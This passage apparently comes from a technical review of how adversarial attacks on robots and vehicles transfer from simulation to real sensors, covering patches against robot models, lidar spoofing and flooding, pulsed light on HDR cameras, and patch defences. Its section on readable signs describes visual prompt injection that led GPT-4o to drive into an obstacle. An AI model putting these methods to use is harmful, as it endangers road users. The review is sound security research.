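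Harder conditions weakened the physical attack further. When someone moved the object during the task, it attracted the robot in 47% of trials in setting A and 40% in setting B. When other things hid 40% to 70% of the object, the rates were 43% and 37%. Under changing light from a monitor, the rates were 37% and 33%, but under steady dim or bright light they were between 47% and 57%.

For comparison, the researchers changed the policy's network within the simulator. A pattern that attracted the original policy in 79% of runs attracted three others in 57% to 71%. Changing the network therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points, about as much as moving from the simulator to the robot, which lowered it by 3 to 23. Both changes together could lower it considerably more, but the study doesn't report that combination.

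### Patches against robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces the robot's movements. Lu and colleagues computed an adversarial patch using one such model, OpenVLA-7B, and tested it on others. The patch covered 5% of the image and didn't hide any object needed for the task.

Their main results have columns headed "Simulated" and "Physical", but both sets of results appear to come from the LIBERO simulator. "Physical" seems to mean that the researchers computed the patch on recordings of real robots. The success rates without a patch are identical in both columns down to the last decimal, as are the rates for a patch of random noise in another table. Separate tests on a physical robot would be unlikely to match the simulator results so exactly.

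| Victim model | Tasks completed, no patch | Patch computed on simulated data | Patch computed on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

Each figure covers 400 simulated runs. On this reading, the last column measures transfer in the opposite direction, from sensor data to a simulator. Patches computed on real recordings were less effective against the two OpenVLA variants than those computed on simulated data. But the researchers used a different version of OpenVLA-7B to compute each kind of patch, one trained on simulated data and the other on real recordings, so the surrogate model differed as well as the data. Neither kind had much effect on π0, whose design is quite different, and the difference between them could be chance.

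There is much less evidence from a real robot. Lu and colleagues tried the patch on three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. Nine failures in nine independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 70% to 100%. The researchers show the robot completing the tasks without the patch, but they describe the test as qualitative and give no failure rates for a blank or random patch. The result shows that the patch can disrupt a real robot, but it can't be compared with the simulated figures to measure a transfer gap.

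They suggest two reasons why physical attacks are harder. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise, blur and distortion, and a real robot's smoothed movements and mechanical tolerance can compensate for some wrong decisions. The first reason could explain why a patch computed on real recordings is weaker. The second can't explain the gap in their table if both columns come from a simulator. Their real robot also never completed its task, although it should have benefited from such compensation.

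### Signs that a model can read

Large vision-language models can read text in a picture, so an attacker can try to mislead them with written commands. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) puts such commands on readable signs. The method uses a language model to propose short phrases and keeps a list of candidates with their results. It then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most pictures of the scene. The attacker needs access only to the victim model's answers, not its internals.

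The researchers tested the signs against GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, which newer models have since overtaken. In the digital tests, software inserted the signs into pictures for three tasks: landing a drone, driving a car and finding a police car from the air. The driving task used real street photographs, while the other two used simulated scenes.

For the physical test, the researchers placed a small robot car in front of another one, so that the correct decision was to stop. They photographed the scene, designed the signs digitally on those photographs, printed the signs, and took new photographs with the robot's camera. The sign, for example "PROCEED ONWARD", was either on the car in front or beside it. The table compares this test with the driving task, which used street photographs that the researchers had kept out of the design process.

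| Model | Street photographs, no sign | Street photographs, inserted sign | Robot camera, no sign | Printed sign on the car | Printed sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

Subtracting the rate without a sign leaves an attack gain for GPT-4o of 80 points on the street photographs and 83 to 88 points with printed signs. For InternVL2.5, the gain was 18 points on the street photographs and 25 to 37 points with printed signs. Printing and photographing the signs therefore caused no visible loss, but the two tests aren't matched. The street scenes contain traffic and pedestrians, while the robot stood in front of a single obstacle in a building, so the physical scene may have been easier to attack. The researchers had also designed the printed signs on photographs of that set-up. The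 success rate of the inserted signs on those photographs would be a much better comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

The control is also incomplete, because for the pictures without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs instead of showing them with a blank or harmless sign. GPT-4o's explanations do suggest that it responded to the words. In one case it mentioned the risk of a collision but chose to go forward because the sign indicated that this was safe. But a model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its answer, so a sign with unrelated text would still have been useful.

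The robot test also measured decisions on photographs. Burbano and colleagues describe their results as a closed-loop hijacking, but their closed-loop success rates come from AirSim, a drone simulator. The simulated drone always chose the safe roof without an attack, and a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the dangerous one in 92% of runs. The study tested a printed sign in front of a real camera and a complete drone flight in a simulator, but it reports no success rate for a real vehicle driving under attack.

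### Do attacks that rely on meaning transfer better?

Attacks that use written words should still work when seen through a real camera. Letters are large, simple shapes, and changes in colour or contrast matter little as long as the letters remain readable. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a letter 10 cm high spans 20 pixels at 5 m. Different models have also learned to read the same words, whereas the weaknesses that a pixel pattern exploits may be particular to one network. This advantage would disappear once the text is too far away for the camera to resolve, and it doesn't exist for a model that can't read.

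Burbano and colleagues compared their signs with an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task. Against LLaVA-1.6, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. Readable signs succeeded in 73% of cases against GPT-4o and 66% against InternVL2.5, but the different models make these rates hard to compare with the patch results. All the tests were digital, so they show that this patch was weak before any printing, not that it would lose more of its effect in print. Lu and colleagues found that optimised patches can almost completely disable some robot models in simulation, so the weak result doesn't apply to patches in general.

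The readable signs depend on colour as well as meaning. On the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of cases, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.8%. In one driving example, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one pair of colours and worked in another. Printing and lighting change colours, so the part of the attack that depends on colour can weaken, as a patch can. Colour mattered much less in the search for a police car, where signs succeeded in 87% of cases with plain colours and 92% with optimised ones.

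Designing an attack for many views may matter as much as using words. When the researchers optimised a separate landing sign for each picture, the signs succeeded in 84% of the pictures used in the design but only 48% of new ones. A sign optimised for the whole set succeeded in 73% of the design pictures and 71% of new ones. Both kinds used readable text, so meaning can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues tested patterned objects that carried no message. These objects still kept about four fifths of their simulated success on a real robot, probably in part because the researchers had optimised them over many distances and angles.

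The evidence is therefore too limited to say that meaning improves transfer. The printed signs show the smallest apparent loss, but their simulated test was the least closely matched to the physical one, and every study used a different model and task. The model-car results don't help settle this because that pattern existed only in software.

A fair test would use one model and one scene to compare a readable sign with an optimised patch of the same size. Researchers would insert both into photographs, then print both and photograph them from the same positions. As a control, they would also test a sign with the same letters in a meaningless order, which would have nearly the same ink, colours and contrast but no message. If the readable sign kept more of its attack gain after printing than the patch did, and the scrambled sign had little effect in either test, this would be good evidence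 that the meaning of the words helps an attack still work when it is printed and photographed.

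## Tests on lidar, radar, camera hardware and production cars

A printed patch can fail because the printer and camera alter it. A lidar attack tested only on recorded data may be physically impossible, because researchers can add false readings that no attacker's device could produce. Tests on physical lidars have checked some of the assumptions about what attackers can do. Tests on cameras have found weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary rendered images.

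### False and missing points in lidar data

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times its echo. If the echo arrives after a time $t$, the object is at a distance of

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that the object is 30 m away. The receiver can't tell an attacker's pulse from a real echo, as *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), a paper on a protected lidar chip, points out. A foreign pulse that arrives after 67 nanoseconds therefore puts a false point at 10 m. Sending such pulses is called lidar spoofing. It can add an object that isn't there, or hide a real one by moving its points elsewhere.

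To study lidar attacks on a dataset, researchers add or move points in a recorded scan instead of firing a laser at the sensor, then run a detector on the result. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used patterns of false points optimised against a particular network. According to Modas and colleagues, the attack created a false vehicle about 5 m ahead in 75% of cases.

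The result of a dataset attack depends on what the software allows the attacker to do. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) limited its dataset attacks to 200 inserted points, the most its researchers could reliably insert by firing lasers at a Velodyne VLP-16, a popular rotating lidar. They also assumed that an attacker could choose the distance and direction of every point by adjusting the delays of the laser pulses. Later papers adopted both the limit and this assumption.

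Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, found that nobody had shown this second ability with a real device. Earlier papers had each tested only one lidar model, nearly always the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues tested nine models and found that the dataset studies had overestimated the attacks in some ways and underestimated them in others.

Earlier studies had underestimated how many false points an attacker could insert into data from the VLP-16 lidar. With better optics and electronics, the researchers inserted more than 6,000, about thirty times the earlier limit, in the shapes of cars, people and written text. An attacker with that many points can reproduce the shape of a car, and so doesn't need an optimised pattern that exploits a weakness in the detector.

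None of the other eight lidars let an attacker create a chosen pattern of points, so the studies had overestimated what an attacker could do to them. Many newer lidars fire at slightly random times. An attacker whose timing is off by 100 nanoseconds misplaces a point by 15 m, which is enough to destroy a carefully designed shape. Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, which marks the pulses so the lidar can recognise its own echoes.

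Hiding objects depended less on the lidar model. Sato and colleagues flooded the receiver with rapid pulses, which requires no knowledge of when the lidar fires. This removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 m, enough to hide five cars. An earlier attack with continuous light had hidden a metal plate about 40 cm wide for less than four seconds. The rapid-pulse attack worked on newer lidars, but few dataset studies had considered it. They usually assumed a more precise attack that did not work on those lidars.

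When the researchers trained the same detector design on different datasets, its measured robustness sometimes changed significantly. The results of a dataset study that used one detector and one training set may therefore not apply to the same design trained on other data.

An attacker can place a specially shaped object in the scene instead of using a laser. Modas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a simulated lidar to design such objects. With full access to the detection system, the researchers produced an object that the system missed 71% of the time. Objects designed without that access had low success rates in a real scene. The attacker's knowledge differed between the two cases, so the results don't show how much the move from simulation to a real scene lowered the success rate.

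### Lidar attacks at driving speed

The nine lidars stood still, at most 10 m from the attacker. Other physical tests had reached 15 m, and in the fastest the victim moved at 5 km/h. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, describes a test of the PLA-LiDAR attack in which the attacker and the victim both drove, but at similar speeds, so the target barely moved relative to the attacker's laser.

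Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that automatically tracks and aims at a moving lidar. They tested it on a car approaching from 110 m away at up to 60 km/h. The flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, which is roughly its braking distance at that speed. The car takes 5.4 seconds to cover those 90 m at 60 km/h, so the attack lasted much longer than the single scans that dataset studies usually alter. At the same speed, the device could also insert at least 1,000 false points.

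Pulse fingerprinting greatly weakened the flooding attack. The group warned in their 2023 paper that fingerprinting might protect less well than people expected, but in 2025 they described it as a strong defence against this attack. They then designed a version of the attack that uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. It removed over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on all three commercial lidars they tested. At 20 m, that area is about 7 m wide, or roughly two lanes. Against the moving car, the new version succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away.

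Removing 96% of the points from an object with 1,000 would leave 40. Whether a detector still finds the object depends on the detector and on where those points lie, so the percentage of points removed doesn't measure how often the object would be hidden.

The researchers also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. The vehicle failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car. Sato and colleagues explain on their project page that they ran this test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, at night and on a private road. The vehicle carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older-generation lidar. The high speed and the crash therefore come from different tests, and the crash doesn't show what would happen with a newer lidar. The researchers also assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height.

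Two papers from 2026 describe the threat as unsolved. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* states that a flooded lidar can still miss pedestrians despite existing protections, and the paper on the protected chip states that adapted attacks still work against timing fingerprints. Both statements cite earlier work and add no independent measurements.

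The success of attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its position depends on the surroundings as well as the lidar. Many robots and cars locate themselves by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that ordinary spoofing often fails against this method in cities and indoors, where scans contain many distinctive features. They changed the shape and timing of the false points to improve the success rate in these places. A test in an empty scene could therefore make ordinary spoofing look more effective than it would be in a city.

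### Radar

For radar, the evidence on transfer from simulation and the evidence on physical attacks come from different experiments. The paired radar images described earlier show how perturbations computed on simulated images transfer to recorded ones, but software inserted the perturbations. A survey by Modas and colleagues describes a physical attack on car radar, in which the attackers measured the radar's signal and transmitted a similar one. This stopped the radar from detecting nearby vehicles, and a variant made it report objects that weren't there. Both attacks worked only against slow vehicles, and the survey gives no simulated results for comparison.

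Measuring any transfer gap for car radar still seems to need a dedicated experiment. Researchers could calculate the false echoes an attack signal would produce for a known radar and scene, transmit that signal at a real unit, and compare how often the attack hides the target in each case.

### Pulsed light and cameras that combine exposures

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which combines several exposures taken in quick succession. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The technique assumes that the light stays the same across exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that breaks this assumption with a pulsed lamp.

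Let $E$ be the strength of the attacker's light at the camera, $W_b$ the time during which exposure $b$ collects light, and $p(t)$ the lamp's output on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra light in that exposure is proportional to

$$Q_b = E\int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt .$$

If the camera takes exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds one after another, a very short flash at a random moment in the sequence has an 88% chance of falling in the longest exposure. That exposure shows a much brighter scene than the other two, so the camera has to combine inconsistent images.

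A typical rendered dataset can't reveal this weakness because each image is computed in one step, under constant light. A simulator can include it, but only if someone models the separate exposures. Domeke and colleagues did this in the graphics program Blender, and then tested seven physical cameras in a fixed indoor set-up. Their two sets of results disagree about the direction of the effect:

| Condition | Simulated camera | iPhone 16 Pro | Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 |
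|---|---|---|---|
| Dark surroundings | Darker by 15% to 80% | Brighter by 60 units | Brighter by 6 units |
| Brightest surroundings tested | Brighter by 1% to 3% | Darker by 5 units | Almost unchanged |
| Lamp further away | Weaker effect | Weaker effect | Mostly weaker effect |
| Stronger lamp | Steadily stronger effect | Rises, then falls | Falls, then rises |

The simulation correctly predicted that distance and bright surroundings weaken the attack. But in the dark it predicted a darker picture, whereas the median frame from each physical camera was brighter. The comparison is rough because the lamp's power and distance differed, and the physical results are in brightness units rather than percentages. Manufacturers also combine exposures differently, so no single simulated camera could match them all.

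A median can also obscure brief failures. The researchers compared the attack with steady light of the same measured strength and with flashes at random rates, to separate the effect of the pulses from that of a bright lamp. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker under attack than under each control.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
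| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These controls are better than those in most of the patch studies, but they make the darkening seem greater than it was. On the Wyze security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack. The attacked picture was therefore 87% darker than the one under steady light, but only about 20% darker than the one with no lamp. The 87% is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which gives a median reduction of 43% for the same comparison. The two figures may describe different frames.

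The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty control trials, a difference that chance can't explain. But the paper doesn't report how often the camera does this in the dark scene without a lamp. If it does so there too, the pulses merely failed to brighten the picture enough to keep the light off.

The camera without HDR is another reason for caution, because its brightness fell by at least half in 27% to 30% of frames. Strong pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera without exploiting HDR. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the most extreme darkening, which was more common on the iPhone and the Wyze camera.

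Another test used a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance program OpenPilot. A pulsed lamp stood 3 m in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 91%. But the cone was brighter than normal in the median frame, and a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign never became darker. The test compared the pulsed lamp only with a lamp that was switched off, not with a steady light, so the results can't show how much of the damage came from the pulses and how much from ordinary glare.

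### Repeated patterns and scratched covers

A stereo camera estimates distance from the small difference between the views of two lenses, much as a person's two eyes do. If the lenses are $B$ metres apart and the focal length is $f$ pixels, a point at distance $Z$ appears shifted between the two pictures by

$$s = \frac{f\,B}{Z}$$

pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$ and $B = 0.12$, a surface 10 m away has a shift of 12 pixels. To find this shift, the software has to recognise the same point in both pictures, which is difficult if the surface has identical stripes. If the stripes repeat every 6 pixels and the software matches each one with its neighbour, it gets a shift of 18 or 6 pixels instead of 12. The surface then seems to be 6.7 m or 20 m away.

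*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving vehicle's perception system then judged part of the other vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Small patterns were sometimes enough. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says that objects such as fences can cause the problem without an attacker.

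The announcement gives no success rates, distances or speeds, and the researchers will present the full study in November 2026. For now, the announcement is evidence that the effect occurs on real equipment, but not of how often it occurs. Unlike the HDR attack, this attack doesn't depend on a camera's electronics. A simulator that renders both views correctly should therefore reproduce the ambiguity, and a simulated dataset would miss it mainly if its scenes contain few repeated patterns.

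Damage to a camera's cover can also distort distance estimates. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested scratch patterns that weren't optimised on data from the physical experiments. Researchers engraved the patterns on transparent covers, placed them in front of real cameras and measured the estimated distance to a vehicle, first while it stood still and then as it drove towards the cameras. Under favourable conditions, the error was much larger than the normal variation in the estimates, so the attack did transfer to hardware. But those conditions included the viewing and lighting angles, which an attacker can't control for long on a moving car.

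### Sign recognition in production cars

In the production-car tests by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 30 combinations failed, although the attacks had worked on research models. The researchers tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't disclose which four, or which result belongs to which car. The table shows how many combinations of surrogate and car each attack method succeeded on.

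| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign hidden | Speed-limit sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

The method with the best published transfer rate fooled none of the cars, although its designers had reported success against a commercial vehicle. Transfer rates between research models were therefore no help in choosing an attack for these cars. The table shows only two successes in total, which is too few to establish a new ranking.

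To test the cars' memory for signs, the researchers displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking usually drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

This memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create. Suppose a car has $m$ separate opportunities to recognise and remember a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at opportunity $j$ with probability $f_j$. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, while a false sign has to fool the car only once:

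$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j , \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j) .$$

If an attack has five opportunities and a 50% chance of success at each, it hides a real sign in only 3% of approaches, because it must succeed all five times, but creates a false sign in 97%, because one success is enough. A test that averages over frames would report a 50% success rate for both.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed stop-sign attacks filmed outdoors from up to 30 m away, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

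| Method | Model used in the design, average over frames | Same model, with memory | Six other models, average over frames | Six other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When the car's memory of signs it has already recognised is included, RP2 and FTE do worse against the model they were designed for than against the others, probably because each attack mostly fails at one range of distances. FTE, for example, succeeded in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 m. Failing over one such range is enough for a car to recognise the sign and remember it.

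SIB was better at hiding signs than at creating false ones when success was averaged over frames, but memory also reverses this comparison. With memory, its estimated success against the other models was 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for creating one. The production-car tests covered only hiding, so their low success rate is little evidence about false signs.

The exact estimates are less reliable than this general pattern because the formulas treat the opportunities as independent. Attacks on neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together, which makes hiding a sign easier than the formula implies. The number of opportunities is also a guess. A car at 30 mph covers the last 30 m in 2.2 seconds. If it needs a full second to remember a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time would hide the sign in 79% of approaches. If it needs only a twentieth of a second, the attack would hide the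 sign in less than 1% of approaches. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range because they couldn't inspect the cars' systems.

The slow test speed may have made the cars look more secure than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50 m to the sign, and at 30 mph it takes less than 4. If an attack had a 90% chance of continuing to work through each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% of the time at 30 mph. Blur and the shorter view of the sign would also change the result at 30 mph, so only a faster test could show whether the cars are less secure at that speed.

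The cars' results are compatible with the memory explanation but don't confirm it. With memory, the formulas predict an average success rate of 12.6% for stop signs on unfamiliar models. On the cars, 2 of the 12 stop-sign combinations succeeded (17%), but the 95% interval runs from 5% to 45%, which also includes the 39% average predicted without memory. One car showed no memory, so memory can't explain the attacks that failed on it.

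The earlier paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because the 2019 claim concerns only one commercial system. Wang and colleagues also found one car that two of their attacks fooled every time, but none of their attacks worked on the other three.

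Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four. They also don't give the cars' software versions, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the vulnerable car or check whether an update has fixed it. Testing each sign three times took more than two hours per car. Testing each sign thirty times would have taken at least ten hours, and the daylight would have changed in that time.

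### When a fooled detector changes what the car does

Even the tests on production cars didn't measure driving. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the sign failed to appear on the car's display at the right time. The hardware studies also stopped at different points between the sensor and the road:

| Attack | What the researchers observed in the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Flooded lidar, Autoware vehicle | A crash into a mock car, in tests at 5 km/h |
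| Pulsed light, parked car with OpenPilot | No planned or blocked path on the display |
| Projected pattern, stereo camera | A distance error large enough to trigger braking |
| Stickers on signs, production cars | A missing sign on the display |

In the OpenPilot test, the display normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way. During the attack, it showed neither path. Domeke and colleagues couldn't see the program's internal decisions, so they don't claim that it would have failed to brake.

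*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by some of the researchers who later tested the production cars, evaluated three published hiding attacks on four object detectors. The researchers combined the detectors with the rest of a driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and measured outcomes such as collisions instead of missed detections. They concluded that limitations in the existing attacks kept them from strongly affecting the whole system, and designed a new attack that takes the system into account.

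In their review *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue, by contrast, that a perception error rarely stays isolated, because planning and control act on it with little human oversight and can amplify it. They see a growing risk in systems that turn camera images directly into driving commands.

Whether a detection error changes how the car drives depends partly on how long the error has to last to do so. A tracker that keeps a record of an object for a few seconds can bridge a short gap in detection, so a patch that hides a pedestrian in half the frames may have no effect on the car. Tracking doesn't protect against a false obstacle in this way, and a car that brakes for one may cause harm before the next frames correct the mistake. Among the hiding attacks, the flooding attack on lidar is the clearest exception, because it kept working for several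 seconds at 60 km/h, longer than ordinary tracking usually keeps a record of an undetected object.

A dataset can help to estimate these effects if it contains whole approaches to an object instead of separate images. Researchers could then report the longest uninterrupted period during which an attack hides the object, and compare it with how long a particular tracker retains an undetected object and with the car's stopping distance. For a production car, they would have to measure the tracker's retention time from outside, as Wang and colleagues did, and repeat the measurement after each software update.

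## Whether defences tested on simulated data hold on sensor data

Some defences change the model, usually through adversarial training. Others are filters that find a patch in the image and remove it before the model processes it. Researchers test both kinds mostly on composited or simulated images. On data from a real sensor, the defence has to work on unfamiliar images, but the attack is often weaker.

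### Patch filters on composited images

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences at finding people whom a patch is meant to hide. They produced 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, and pasted them into photographs from INRIA and COCO to make 94,000 images. The attacker had full access to the detector but, in the main test, did not account for the defence. For each of nine filters, the table shows the average precision for people, averaged over the detectors, and the lowest result.

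| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | Areas that a generative model finds unlike ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Areas that differ in meaning from their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a detector trained on examples | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
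| Adyolo | Patches, with a detector trained on examples | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | The outline of a patch, learned from examples | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense information | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Z-Mask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Areas that a diffusion model finds unusual | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order means little. The best filter overall isn't the best for every detector. With YOLOv7, NutNet lowered average precision from 65.1% without a defence to 63.7%.

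Several of these filters depend heavily on the patches in their training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of them on the new dataset and report an average improvement of 15 points, though the median over all 21 combinations of filter and attack was 8 points. Much of the average improvement came from SAC, which rose from 4% to 71% against a patch called AdvCloak. AdvCloak wasn't in the new training data, so the wider range of examples did help SAC with an unfamiliar patch. It hardly helped Adyolo, which rose from 18% to 22% against the same patch.

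### The same filters on phone photographs

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, five brightness levels, and angles of up to 90° to either side. That is 18 frames per patch, too few to try every combination on every patch, so the results may not fully separate the effects of distance, brightness and angle.

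They report that filters that did well on composited images generally also did well on the photographs. The exception was PAD, which came second on the composited images but fell behind many of the others on the photographs. The main text gives no rank correlation between the two tests, and such a figure could easily obscure PAD's drop. If PAD had fallen from second to seventh of the nine and the others had kept their relative order, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.75, even though PAD would have been a poor choice for a laboratory relying on the digital results.

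PAD still found and removed the printed patches, but it often mistook the person for a patch and removed them too, so the detector could not find them. In the digital test, PAD had already tended to cover large areas of background along with the patch, but this did not lower the score, which depended on finding people. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why the mistake spread to people in the photographs. Running PAD on photographs of the same people without patches would show how many of the misses come from PAD alone.

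PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, which rules it out for a moving vehicle whatever its accuracy.

### When a weak attack flatters the defence

In the photographs, average precision rose from 60% close up to 85% at 9 m, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the attack losing strength. A filter that did nothing at all would therefore seem to improve by 25 points with distance. To separate the filter's contribution, let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the average precision without an attack, $A_{\text{att}}$ the value under attack, and $A_{\text{def}}$ the value under attack with the defence switched on. The share of the damage that the defence repairs is

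$$H = \frac{A_{\text{def}}-A_{\text{att}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{att}}} .$$

Suppose the clean score is 95% at both distances, and a filter raises the score under attack to 88% at both. Close up, the filter recovers 28 of the 35 points lost to the attack, or 80%. At 9 m it recovers 3 of 10, or 30%. The filter therefore recovers a much smaller share of the loss at long range, even though the final scores are identical.

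The filters did worst when the camera was within 30° of face-on, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in bright light, but the attacks were also weaker there. Neither result alone shows that the filters work better or worse under those conditions.

Printing, like distance, can weaken an attack. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of undefended object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed patches lowered it only to 0.90.

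A weak attack can also make a defence look worse if the measure is improvement rather than the final score. Zheng and colleagues conclude that filters cope badly with natural-looking patches, based on how little average precision the filters add against them. NAPGuard, for example, added 43 points against the conspicuous T-SEA patches and only 8 against the natural-looking GNAP patches. But the GNAP patches had done much less damage to begin with, and the final score was slightly higher against GNAP (81%) than against T-SEA (79%). The overlap between the area NAPGuard marked and the true patch is better evidence for their conclusion, since it was 77% for T-SEA and only 11% for GNAP. NutNet's overlap was higher for GNAP (39%) than for T-SEA (18%), so not all filters share this difficulty.

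Tests of defences need a harmless control patch as much as tests of attacks do. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patterns seen from almost directly above, points out that without one, a filter gets credit for removing an effect that comes partly from an object's mere presence.

### Defences inside a driving simulator

*CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, describes a tool that uses the CARLA simulator to generate driving datasets containing adversarial attacks, so that defences can be compared. The tool covers four tasks: labelling every pixel, drawing boxes around objects, locating objects in three dimensions with a stereo camera, and estimating depth from one camera.

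The user chooses a task, a town and a place for the patch, either a roadside billboard or the back of a truck. The program puts the camera car at random positions near that surface, adds random traffic and pedestrians, and saves the images with their labels. The researchers use 100 images without a patch to optimise a patch against a particular network, then load it into CARLA as the surface of the billboard. They generate three test sets of 50 images each, with the optimised patch, a random patch and no patch. All three sets use the same random seed, so corresponding images differ only in the patch.

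The published tests cover nine billboard scenes and one truck scene, all at noon in clear weather. They measured how well three defences, FPDA, HyperNeuron and Z-Mask, could detect whether an image contained an attack. Members of the same group had designed Z-Mask. All three defences look for unusually strong activity inside the network. They worked well in most scenes, with Z-Mask the most consistent, but all three did poorly on two of the billboards and on the truck.

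Z-Mask and LGS also had to cover or smooth the patch so that the network could work normally. Their results varied widely between scenes. For one of the pixel-labelling networks, the patch did little harm in six of the ten scenes, and the defence made the output worse in those scenes. In the box-drawing task, average precision barely changed with the attack or the defence. The researchers could still see the patch's effect in the images, and they call for better measures.

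Nesti and colleagues did not check any of these results against real images. They acknowledge that CARLA's images differ clearly from real driving photographs and that this casts doubt on how far the results generalise. The set-up adds to the doubt, because they adjusted three of the networks to CARLA's images before testing and also used CARLA for the examples of normal scenes that some defences needed. Those defences may classify real streets as abnormal.

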